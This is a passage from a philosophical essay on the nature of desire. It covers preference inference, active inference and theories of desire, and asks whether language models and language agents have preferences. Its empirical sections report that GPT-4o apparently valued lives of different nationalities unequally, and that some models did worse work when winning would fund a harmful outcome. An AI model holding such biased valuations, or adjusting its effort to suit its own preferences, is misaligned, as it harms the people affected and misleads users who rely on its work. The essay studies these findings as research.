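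When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds only a short instruction, so the anti-planner is about as simple as the planner. The last two descriptions are among the simplest possible, because a program can construct them directly from the policy. But a realistic description of a person has to include her particular biases. In one experiment, for example, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity may favour the absurd descriptions over the realistic one, though they argue for this last step only informally. The results also depend on the programming language,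 since one could invent a language in which the realistic description is very short.

For agents that never make mistakes, I think it's reasonable to say that the planner and the anti-planner differ only in notation. An engineer who stores costs instead of rewards, and programs a robot to pick the lowest cost, has not built a robot that wants to fail. But this doesn't resolve the problem for agents that do make mistakes, such as people. If a smoker resolves to quit and then buys cigarettes, he may want to quit and have planned badly, or he may want the cigarettes more and have planned well. His purchase is consistent with both explanations, even though he wants different things in each.

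People still agree fairly often about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what is reasonable that we did not learn from observation alone, similar to those Davidson thought interpretation requires. We may instead rely on evidence that their setting leaves out. A policy specifies what an agent does but not the process that produces the behavior, so examining the smoker's brain or listening to him explain himself might tell us more than tracking his purchases for another year.

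### Desires as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, represents an agent's preferences as expectations about what it will observe, rather than as separate numbers for utility. In this theory, the agent has a model that predicts its observations, and it acts to make them match those expectations. A thirsty agent "expects" to be drinking soon, and goes to the fridge to make that happen.

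Suppose its preferred probabilities are 0.9 for having its thirst quenched and 0.1 for staying thirsty. It predicts that going to the fridge would quench its thirst with probability 0.8, and that staying put would do so with probability 0.05. It scores each action by the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities:

- Fridge: 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54
- Stay: 0.05 ln 0.9 + 0.95 ln 0.1 ≈ −2.19

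Going to the fridge has the higher score. The full theory adds a bonus for actions that provide information, such as checking whether there is any juice.

The logarithms serve as utilities. Being quenched scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.2 more than being thirsty. We could also reverse the calculation and turn any ordinary list of utilities for a finite number of outcomes into preferred probabilities. So a state's mathematical form, such as whether it is a probability, doesn't determine whether it is a belief or a desire.

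Active inference still distinguishes belief from desire by how the agent uses two sets of probabilities. Evidence revises the probabilities it predicts, while the agent acts to fulfil the ones it prefers. For example, the agent predicts with probability 0.95 that it will be thirsty in a minute if it stays put, but "expects" this, in the special sense, with probability 0.1. If experience corrected the preferred probabilities as it corrects the predictions, an agent that went without water for long enough would stop wanting any. An observer who saw only the agent's choices would again have trouble telling the two sets apart.

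### Language models as a test case

Researchers can apply these methods to language models on a scale that would exhaust a person, because the models will answer thousands of questions about which of two things they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

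They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent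 of the time. The team concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The exchange rates drew the most criticism. Researchers asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, without saying that saving one group meant letting the other die, so the model might have been choosing the more welcome piece of news. When one critic reran the test and spelled out who would die in each case, the rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. Hausman's point applies here too, because what the answers reveal depends on what the model took the options to be.

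Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the setting more systematically by asking five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting at all. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. This is a serious problem for estimates of how much a model values a life. It is a smaller problem for the claim that the model has preferences, because people also answer differently depending on who they are with.

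Even a consistent choice can be hard to interpret. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a test in which the model Grok 3 chose among four meaningless labels in changing orders. It chose whichever label came first all 50 times, but it chose the label "RV" only 11 times. An experimenter who recorded only the labels would have missed the pattern. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, keeps a habit like this from being mistaken for a preference between outcomes, but it doesn't show that the system has such a preference.

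Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a language model has a single preference ranking. In a dilemma about a runaway car, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models, they found that one ranking with independent random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. They suggest treating a model as a kind of parliament. However, several rankings were also needed to explain some models' answers about which of two cities has more people. Conflicting values are an implausible explanation for those answers, so the mixture may partly reflect different ways of reaching an answer.

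All these studies rely on what models say they would choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models shared several preferences, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. These choices are better evidence than an answer of "A" or "B" alone, because they determine what the model does next.

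Wanting something normally affects more than choice, and people often work harder for a prize they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. The utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

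The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and Ramsey's method also fails if the subject doubts that anyone will pay. But they did not ignore the promises completely, since they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that how long models keep working on a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. So some of these models' preferences do seem to affect how they work, but we cannot tell which ones from consistent choices alone.

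## Is a disposition to act enough for a desire?

Several of the language models just described consistently chose one outcome over another, but worked no harder when the outcome they preferred depended on their work. If wanting something involves trying to get it, this is evidence that they did not want that outcome. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe set idle wishes aside and held that someone who does nothing towards getting a thing does not want it in the sense that interested her. She gave the example of a dog that smells meat behind a door, scratches round the edges and snuffles along the bottom. For Anscombe, trying to get the meat includes both moving towards it and having some awareness that it is there.

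That sense excludes the thirsty woman who stays on the phone. Later philosophers therefore replaced trying with a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two definitions of this kind, in which *p* can be any state of affairs:

- Simple version: a creature desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*.
- Michael Smith's version: a creature desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it thinks would probably make *p* true.

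Lauria and Deonna (2017) write in *The Nature of Desire* that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states that motivate, and that few have defended this assumption in detail. Smith's version defines desire partly in terms of belief, which makes it circular if belief is also defined in terms of desire. Lewis's method could remove the circularity by defining the two together, but the definition might still be false.

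### Four hard cases

The simple version implies that the woman with a stutter desires to stutter, but Smith's version doesn't, because she would skip coffee before giving a speech if she believed it brought on her stutter.

Dennis Stampe's nervous tennis player is a harder case. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him so anxious that he serves that way. His belief about what would cause a double fault has led him to do it, even though he dreads double-faulting. Smith could reply that the word "whatever" in his definition excludes this player, who isn't disposed to step over the baseline as he serves, though he knows that this is a fault too. But a player with worse nerves might find himself doing anything he believed would lose the point. He would meet Smith's definition and still want to win. Some philosophers exclude him by requiring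 that a desire have the function of producing the action, which an anxious belief does not have.

People also seem to want things that no action could bring about. Timothy Schroeder's examples are wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Calling these wishes instead of desires only changes the label unless wishes differ from desires in some further way. A better reply, from David Wall, is that the dispositions exist even though sensible people are unlikely to act on them. A man who regrets an insult might well go back and prevent it if he came to believe in time travel. This reply doesn't work for the committee example, because a decision brought about by one's own efforts would not be what one wanted.

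The last case is a father who goes to a parents' meeting only because he thinks he ought to. He expects to be bored, and he says truthfully that he doesn't want to go. But he is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him there, so on Smith's definition he desires to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. If they are right, Smith's definition treats two different states as one. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter, because people also say "he must have wanted to go, or he'd have stayed at home". Smith answers that a belief can't move anyone by itself, so the father must have some desire, perhaps to do his duty. To defend this answer, Smith needs a way to tell beliefs from desires.

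### Direction of fit

Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes down butter when the basket contains margarine, he should correct his list. If the shopper has butter on his list but margarine in his basket, he should change what is in the basket. Philosophers compare beliefs to the detective's list and desires to the shopper's, and call this difference direction of fit.

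Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguished beliefs from desires by what they tend to do. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and dispose the person to bring *p* about. If Nora sees that the tea tin is empty, she stops believing there is tea in it, but if she wants there to be tea in it, she goes to the shop. Smith then argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire. It would follow that the father desires to be at the meeting, because his goal persists when he sees that he is still at home and leads him to get into the car.

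The father's state could still be a belief. He believes that he *ought* to be at the meeting, and he would stop believing this if he learned that the school had cancelled it. Seeing that he is at home doesn't change his belief, because being at home is no evidence against it. A single state could therefore respond to evidence about his duty, as beliefs do, and move him to go to the meeting, as desires do. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", and Smith's test doesn't rule it out. Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith himself calls the Humean view of motivation, which he defends, a dogma.

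The word "perceives" is also a problem. If perceiving that not-*p* only means that not-*p* appears true, then beliefs often survive it. In a familiar illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal, but people who have measured them still believe that they are equal. If perceiving means accepting what one sees, it is already a belief, so the account explains belief in terms of belief.

Lloyd Humberstone proposed that a believer has a background intention not to believe *p* if *p* is false, while someone with a desire intends that *p* be so, given that she desires it. This explanation relies on both intention and desire, and a rat presumably has no intentions about its beliefs. Alex Gregory objected to both proposals in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), and argued that we should understand direction of fit in terms of norms: beliefs ought to fit the world, and the world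 ought to fit desires. Taken at face value, the claim about desires is false of a bully's desire to hurt someone. Lauria and Deonna describe a milder idea, that it would be wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated. But people are often right to give up hopeless ambitions.

We can define direction of fit without mentioning norms or desires by calling a state belief-like if the world tends to change it to match, and desire-like if it tends to change the world to match. A thermostat has both kinds of state, since its sensor reading is belief-like and its setting is desire-like. So this definition can distinguish a system's belief-like states from its desire-like ones, but a system can have both without wanting anything.

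### Pleasure

If action doesn't separate the father from someone who is looking forward to the meeting, feeling might:

- A creature desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that *p* and displeasure when it seems that not-*p*.

Galen Strawson gave the best-known argument for a theory of this kind in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They think, see and feel, but they have no means of acting and no disposition to act. If sunshine delights one of them and clouds depress it, we would naturally say it wants the sun to come out. A defender of Smith might reply that the Weather Watcher would act if it believed it could. That may be true of a paralysed person, but a Weather Watcher has never had anything in its body that could underlie such a disposition, so the reply seems to describe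 a different creature.

Carolyn Morillo used neuroscience to argue that episodes of pleasure are desires. She identified pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and held that this release also combines with belief to start actions. Later evidence counts against identifying pleasure with dopamine release, since Berridge and Robinson found that rats deprived of this dopamine system still seemed to enjoy the taste of food.

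Another objection is that people are usually pleased *because* they got what they wanted, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. This rules out Morillo's view that desire is pleasure itself more clearly than it rules out the definition above, which identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure. Even so, "she was pleased because she wanted it" seems to explain more than "she was pleased because she was disposed to be".

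The best counterexample to the view that desire requires pleasure is in Sinhababu's *What desire is* (2005), which draws the opposite conclusion from it. The paper describes the Neutrals, who are just like us except that they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. A Neutral who sees his baby crawling towards a busy street rushes to stop it, with all his attention on the baby, but feels no fear then and no horror afterwards. Sinhababu thinks that the Neutral acts but has no desires. Many people would say instead that he obviously wants to save his baby, which would make pleasure unnecessary for desire.

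### Seeming good

A view that may go back to Socrates connects desire with value:

- A creature desires *p* if and only if it believes that *p* is good.

The best argument that a disposition to act is not enough for a desire is a case Warren Quinn devised against theories like Smith's. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though he didn't want to hear music or news and saw nothing good in a radio's being on. On Smith's definition he would desire that radios be on, but most people would call his state a compulsion. It seems to fall short of a desire because he sees no value in what he is disposed to do. Anscombe had similarly argued that we don't understand a man who says he wants a saucer of mud unless he can tell us what is desirable about having one.

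The obvious counterexamples are a smoker who wants a cigarette he thinks would be bad in every way, and a depressed man who believes it would be good to see his friends but doesn't want to. Lewis raised a more general objection in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel, where he tested the idea that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it is good.

Let *A* be the proposition that Nora drinks tea tonight, and *G* the proposition that it would be good if she did. *C*(*G*) is her degree of belief in *G*, and *V*(*A*) is the strength of her desire for *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G*), whatever evidence she has. Decision theory supplies the other premise. *V*(*A*) is the average value of the ways things might turn out if *A* is true, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is given *A*, and learning a fact doesn't alter the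 value of any complete way things might turn out. A short version of the proof then runs as follows:

1. Nora has no idea whether she will drink tea or whether it would be good. She gives a probability of ¼ to each of the four combinations. So *C*(*G*) = ½, and by the thesis *V*(*A*) = ½.
2. A friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one of *A* and *G* is true. This rules out the combination in which she drinks no tea and tea would not be good. The other three now have a probability of ⅓ each.
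3. *G* is true in two of those three, so *C*(*G*) has risen to ⅔.
4. *V*(*A*) hasn't moved. It depends only on what she expects if *A* is true, and the combination she ruled out was one in which *A* is false. So *V*(*A*) is still ½.
5. By the thesis, *V*(*A*) should now equal *C*(*G*). But ½ is not ⅔, so the thesis is false.

With other numbers, the same news will still make the two quantities differ for anyone who gives *G* some probability and isn't already certain that *A* or *G* is true.

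Huw Price replied that the strength of a desire should match how strongly the person believes the thing is good *on the supposition that it happens*. For Nora, this degree of belief is ½ both before and after the friend speaks, so the conflict disappears. The proof also concerns an exact equation for rational people, so it doesn't refute the looser claim that people want only what they think is good in some way, though the smoker's case might.

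Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the proof altogether by replacing belief with something more like perception:

- A creature desires *p* if and only if *p* appears good to it.

The two equal lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and a cigarette can still seem good to someone who believes it is bad. Stampe pointed out that a person can consistently say that something is good but doesn't seem good to her. He thought she could not consistently say that she wants it but that it doesn't seem good to her at all. This view accounts well for the smoker and the depressed man. The rat is the best counterexample, because rats want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. Stampe and Oddie could reply that something can appear good to an animal that lacks the concept of goodness. They would then have to explain what this appearance is in a rat,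 and if it is only the rat's being drawn to something, their explanation of desire is circular.

### Attention

Scanlon described a further sense of desire, in which wanting something directs a person's attention. He used it to give a sufficient condition for the desires someone is feeling at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends his idea to the rest:

- A creature desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to keep having its attention drawn to reasons for *p*, or to reasons against not-*p*.

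Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is wanting a new computer. He eagerly read the advertisements and kept thinking about the features of new models, though he believed a new machine would be of no real benefit to him. The attention theory explains how he could want one against his own judgement, and it may describe such wanting better than an account based only on a tendency to buy.

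However, desire also directs attention to things other than reasons. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, notices news about the game and people discussing it, and may never think about why a win would be good. Conversely, a student preparing to argue for a motion in a debate may keep thinking of reasons for it all week without caring whether it passes.

### Requiring two features, or enough of them

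Each of these theories fails on someone who has one feature of desire without the others, which is a reason to try combining them. Sinhababu proposed two conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a person to desire *B*. First, if she has in mind a belief that some action can bring *B* about, she will take that action. Second, at least one of the following is true: growing more confident of *B* pleases her, growing less confident displeases her, vividly imagining *B* pleases her, or vividly imagining something incompatible with *B* displeases her.

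Sinhababu's readers objected to the first condition within hours. One said he wanted to be rich and believed he could get rich by killing Sinhababu and taking his money, but had no plans to do it. Another imagined a diner who wants a glass of water but is shot dead before she can ask the waitress. The first condition implies that she never wanted the water. Sinhababu changed "will do it" to "is motivated to do it", and added that people do what they are most motivated to do. This answers the murder example but relies on "motivated", which is very close in meaning to "wants". When a reader suggested using dispositions instead, Sinhababu replied that this might protect him from counterexamples but seemed "dishonorably imprecise".

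The second condition excludes the Neutrals. A reader tested the first with the reverse case, the Listful, whose children feel about sweets just as ours do and enjoy getting them, but never do anything to get them. Sinhababu thought it clear that the Listful lack desires, and admitted that the Neutrals were harder. He also allowed that "desire" may express two concepts, one for any state that motivates and one for states with a certain feeling. The case of the Listful seems less clear than he thought once we consider the Weather Watchers. A Listful child seems not to want sweets largely because she passes up chances to get them, whereas a Weather Watcher never has a chance to act. Sinhababu's revised first condition applies only to people who believe they can do something, so a Weather Watcher meets it trivially and counts as wanting sunshine.

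On the cluster view, no single feature is necessary. A creature desires *p* if and only if it has enough of the features typical of desire, which could be effects of an inner state, as Lewis held, or patterns that justify an interpreter, as Davidson did. Here is how the cases fare on the four features discussed so far:

| Case | Disposed to act | Disposed to feel pleasure | Sees it as good | Attends to reasons for it |
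|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and her tea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Weather Watcher and sunshine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Neutral and his baby's safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The father and the meeting | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Quinn and the radios | Yes | No | No | No |

If any two features are enough, everyone here has a desire except Quinn. If a desire requires three, the father's case is doubtful, which matches how unsure people are about him. The cluster view also explains why a desire can keep the same strength while its effects vary. A father may find the idea of a dog biting his daughter much more upsetting than that of her catching chickenpox, even if he thinks they would harm her equally. A pleasure theorist seems forced to say that he wants her to avoid the bite more than the chickenpox. A cluster theorist can treat the feeling as one sign among several.

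A cluster account can still state necessary and sufficient conditions. "At least two of these four" is a strict condition that any system either meets or fails, and it is equivalent to a list of six pairs of features, any one of which is enough. Cluster theorists give up strictness when they say "enough" without giving a number. They have good reason to, since nothing about the cases makes two the right number instead of three. They also rarely list all the features or say how much each one counts. This looser account is probably right about how people use the word "desire", but it doesn't settle whether a system with about half the features has desires, and those are the systems people argue about.

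### Language agents

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and adds a memory and some means of acting. The standard example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a file of sentences recording its past, goals and observations. The program selects the relevant sentences and prompts the language model for the character's next action. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited people around town, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into her plans.

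Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that on most theories such agents have beliefs and desires. They apply each theory in turn:

- Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are inner representations that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly obey common-sense psychology. A stored sentence saying that the character desires a party has a meaning, helps to cause the invitations, and leads to roughly what we would expect of someone who wanted a party.
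- Robert Stalnaker held that to desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if one's beliefs were true. An agent that satisfies Fodor will have such dispositions.
- Davidson and Dennett require that we can make good sense of its behaviour as rational by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Without the party, it would be hard to see what the character's conversations had in common.
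- Lewis requires states that fit the platitudes of common sense, and the programmers designed the stored sentences to do so.

The exception is the pleasure theory, which excludes language agents if they can't feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the theories, which philosophers defended on other grounds, make it more likely than most people suppose that language agents have desires that matter morally, but they don't claim to have proved this.

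One worry is that the language model only works out what a character with that goal would do, as a novelist does, and nobody thinks that characters in novels want things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a marionette, however lifelike, wants nothing because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. This answer would be a problem for them if the language model had beliefs of its own about what the character would do, because the model would then look much like a puppeteer. They could reply that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to a person's cerebral cortex, but then the case depends on where we draw the agent's boundary.

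Those who think desire requires feeling can say that theories like Stalnaker's omit feeling only because their inventors were thinking of human beings, who have it anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that existing theories could have left out a condition for this reason, but they want an argument for adding one. They also find it conceivable that a moral desire could move someone to do his duty without pleasure. A pleasure theorist will say that such a person acts without desire, as McDowell and Scanlon say of the father, so the example is unlikely to change anyone's mind. The Neutrals are a better test. The Smallville character has roughly the same features as a Neutral, since she acts on her goal and the program uses her goals to determine what she should notice. People who think the Neutral wants to save his baby can't cite lack of feeling as a reason to deny that the character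 wants a party.

They could cite instability instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent, and they chose language agents partly because a stored file makes behaviour more regular. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gives some support to this doubt. It compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, but the models' answers to questions about their own welfare changed when the researchers changed the prompts in ways that should have made no difference. A file fixes the wording of a goal, but the model still has to interpret it every time. In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), Bradley argues that both the outputs and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the relevant states.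 Models better than the now very old one used in Smallville may remove doubts about outputs, but they would not by themselves change the architecture.

The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a more specific objection from Patrick Butlin. He accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent their goals, but he thinks a goal can be as isolated as Quinn's urge to turn on radios. For a goal to be a desire, the system must use it in practical reasoning, and must have acquired it by a process that tends to make its desires fit together. People revise their desires when they find that some frustrate others, as when someone who wants both to get fit and to stay in bed eventually adjusts one of those desires. The Smallville characters got their goals from a programmer, and although they reflect on their memories, they don't revise their goals in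 this way. If someone replaced the sentence about the party with one about keeping everybody at home, the character would presumably pursue that goal just as readily.

This seems a stronger reply than the one from feeling, because it identifies something missing from both Quinn and the Smallville character. But it may exclude too much. Most people would say that a newborn baby wants milk, even though the baby did not acquire that interest by adjusting it to other desires. Butlin would probably accept this consequence, since PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2017 paper of his arguing that hunger is not a desire. His condition also excludes the Smallville characters only as Park and colleagues built them. A programmer could let the characters revise their goals whenever two goals conflicted, and Butlin would then have much less reason to deny that they want anything.

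## Can biological function or learning settle what is desired?

A hungry newborn cries and turns its head until it gets milk, and then it settles. Russell took hunger as his model of desire in animals, and believed the same account applied to people. He defined a behaviour-cycle as a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle, normally bringing a period of rest, is the cycle's purpose, and the animal desires that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts.

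On this definition an animal need not have the purpose in mind. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks, so Russell thought an impulse must prompt each step. He called desire "a push, not a pull". The push is discomfort, which he defined as the property a sensation has when it stimulates movements that tend to end that sensation. A desire is conscious if it comes with a true belief about what would end the discomfort, but people's beliefs about this are often wrong. For example, a jilted man who is too proud to admit that he wants revenge may decide that he wants to travel round the world. He finds travel disappointing until he hears that the woman has been jilted in turn.

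Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell would have to say that Wittgenstein had wanted the punch. He also pointed out that we sometimes say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", which makes no sense if the wish was for whatever satisfied it. In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann distinguishes what would fulfil a desire from what would merely quieten it. For example, Annie may eat the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or she may eat a cheese sandwich and be happier than the ham one would have made her.

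Russell could say the punch was an accident that interrupted the cycle without completing it. But Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, argues that we can't tell accidents from completions until we know what the animal wants. If a bottle slips from a man's fingers and smashes, his movements don't show whether he wanted a drink or wanted to drop a bottle. Griffin also considers a statistical version, on which the purpose is whatever cycles of that kind tend to end in. Searches for apples rarely end in punches, so the punch would not count as the purpose. However, we would first have to know which searches were for apples, and this version also implies that a police force that seldom catches anyone wants criminals to escape.

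### Whyte's three steps

In 1991 the philosopher Jamie Whyte repaired Russell's theory by distinguishing outcomes that only end a desire from those that also make the person more likely to repeat the action that led to them. Sour milk can end someone's desire for food, but it won't send him back to the same carton the next time he is hungry. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006) states the repaired rule roughly as follows. A desire is for an outcome if the desire causes some action, the action causes the outcome, the outcome ends the desire, and the ending of the desire makes it more likely to cause the same action in future. For example, a woman who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, eats some, stops wanting it, and is more likely to try the fridge next time. The rule excludes the punch, because a man who is punched under an apple tree is no more likely to go back there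 when he is hungry.

The rule can't cover a desire to be cremated, since nobody is around afterwards to stop wanting it or to learn from it. Whyte therefore proposed three steps:

1. The rule about ending and reinforcement fixes what some basic desires are for.
2. Those desires fix the contents of beliefs. A belief is true in whatever circumstances would guarantee the success of any action that it and any desire combine to cause.
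3. Those beliefs fix the contents of the remaining desires. A desire is for whatever is bound to result from the actions it causes, if the beliefs behind them are true.

Suppose the first step tells us that thirst is a desire for a drink. The woman goes to the fridge because of her thirst and a certain belief, and the trip will succeed if there is a drink inside, so she believes there is a drink in the fridge. Similarly, if a man signs a form at an undertaker's, and signing it would guarantee his cremation if his beliefs about the form were true, then he wants to be cremated.

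Chandler objects that the procedure cannot get from the second step to the third. Either the woman's belief combines only with thirst to cause actions, or it also combines with other desires, such as a wish to give her guest something cold. If it combines only with thirst, we can work out its content, but we can't use it to identify what any further desires are for. If it combines with others, the second step requires the success of *any* desire it combines with, so we need to know what the others are for before we can work out the belief, yet the procedure was supposed to use the belief to work out what they are for.

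Whyte could weaken the second step so that it mentions only basic desires. The procedure could then start, but the contents it produced would be too coarse. Thirst alone would give the woman the belief that there is something drinkable in the fridge, but she believes that there is juice. Beliefs about undertakers' forms hardly ever help anyone get a drink, so it is hard to see how thirst could determine their content at all. Chandler also doubts the third step, because true beliefs may guarantee much more than the person cares about. For example, the woman's trip to the fridge is bound to let some cold air out, which she doesn't want.

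The first step also has a problem. Chocolate ends the desire through its taste and its effects on the body, which also result from going to the fridge and reinforce going there. The rule therefore fits the sweetness and the chocolate equally well, so it doesn't determine which of them the woman wants.

### What desires are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce, and the noise didn't. Philosophers of biology call this account of function the selected-effects theory. It explains why a heart that stops has failed at something, even if it has no designer, owner or observer. Feedback accounts of goals could not provide such a standard of failure.

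Ruth Millikan and David Papineau applied this idea to the mind in the 1980s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, a desire is a state with the function of producing certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. This excludes the nervous tennis player's anxious belief, because causing double faults isn't its function. The view is less helpful with the father who goes to a meeting out of duty, because a belief that one ought to do something might also have the function of getting one to do it.

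Functions come in chains, which makes it hard to tell from a desire's function what the desire is for. Natural selection presumably favoured the desire for sex because sex led to children, but a couple using contraception want sex and usually don't want a child. A defender can say that the desire's own function is to bring about sex, which in turn has the function of producing children. That is right, but the theory has to explain why the desire is for sex and not for the later effect. The same question arises for Russell's bird, whose nest-building exists because it leads to chicks.

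Ben's desire for skates also needs an explanation, because his distant ancestors never saw any. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can give something a function, just as natural selection can. Shea specifies these processes because something can persist through its effects without having a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons each person who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

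Both kinds of function depend on the past. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself. Suppose the copy goes to a fridge and drinks some juice. On these accounts he didn't want the juice, because natural selection did not produce him and he has never learned anything, so none of his states has a function. A few successful trips to the fridge would presumably give him some desires, though he might feel and behave exactly as before.

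Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion about agency, that such a creature would not immediately be an agent. A defender of the conclusion about desire could say that the theory describes what desire is in the creatures that exist, just as doctors learned what polio is when the polio virus was discovered. But the virus explains patients' symptoms, whereas the copy's history, or lack of one, doesn't help explain why he went to the fridge, since his present brain is enough to explain that. This is a good reason to think that he wants the juice, and so that history isn't necessary for desire.

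### Desire as what drives learning

Fred Dretske gave learning a larger part in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). In Butlin's example of the theory, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. When it sees one, its visual system enters a certain state, and because that state goes with red pellets, the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action governed by thought. On his view, desires determine which outcomes drive this learning, so a hungry bird learns to peck when pecking gets it food because it wants food.

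Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that simple devices and plants would otherwise qualify. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heater. The scarlet gilia, a wild plant, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Excluding these cases is convenient but doesn't explain why learning should matter, and Butlin grants that the requirement needs more justification.

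Timothy Schroeder went further than Dretske and defined desire by learning alone:

- A creature desires *p* if and only if it uses representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the mechanism behind the later version of the reward theory, which Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. The brain's reward system continually calculates how much reward to expect next and how much it is getting now. The received reward minus the expected reward is an error signal, which corrects future expectations. Suppose Nora's system expects 2 units of reward from a new tea and gets 5, an error of +3. If the system corrects half of each error, it will expect 3.5 units next time, and she will be more likely to buy that tea again.

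On this theory, a standing desire is a way the system is organised. Schroeder compares it to a light bulb wired to a switch. Representing the desired thing flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light. Ben still wants skates when he is asleep because the wiring is still there. Quinn's man who turns on radios has no such desire, because Quinn does not describe the man's brain as treating a playing radio as a reward.

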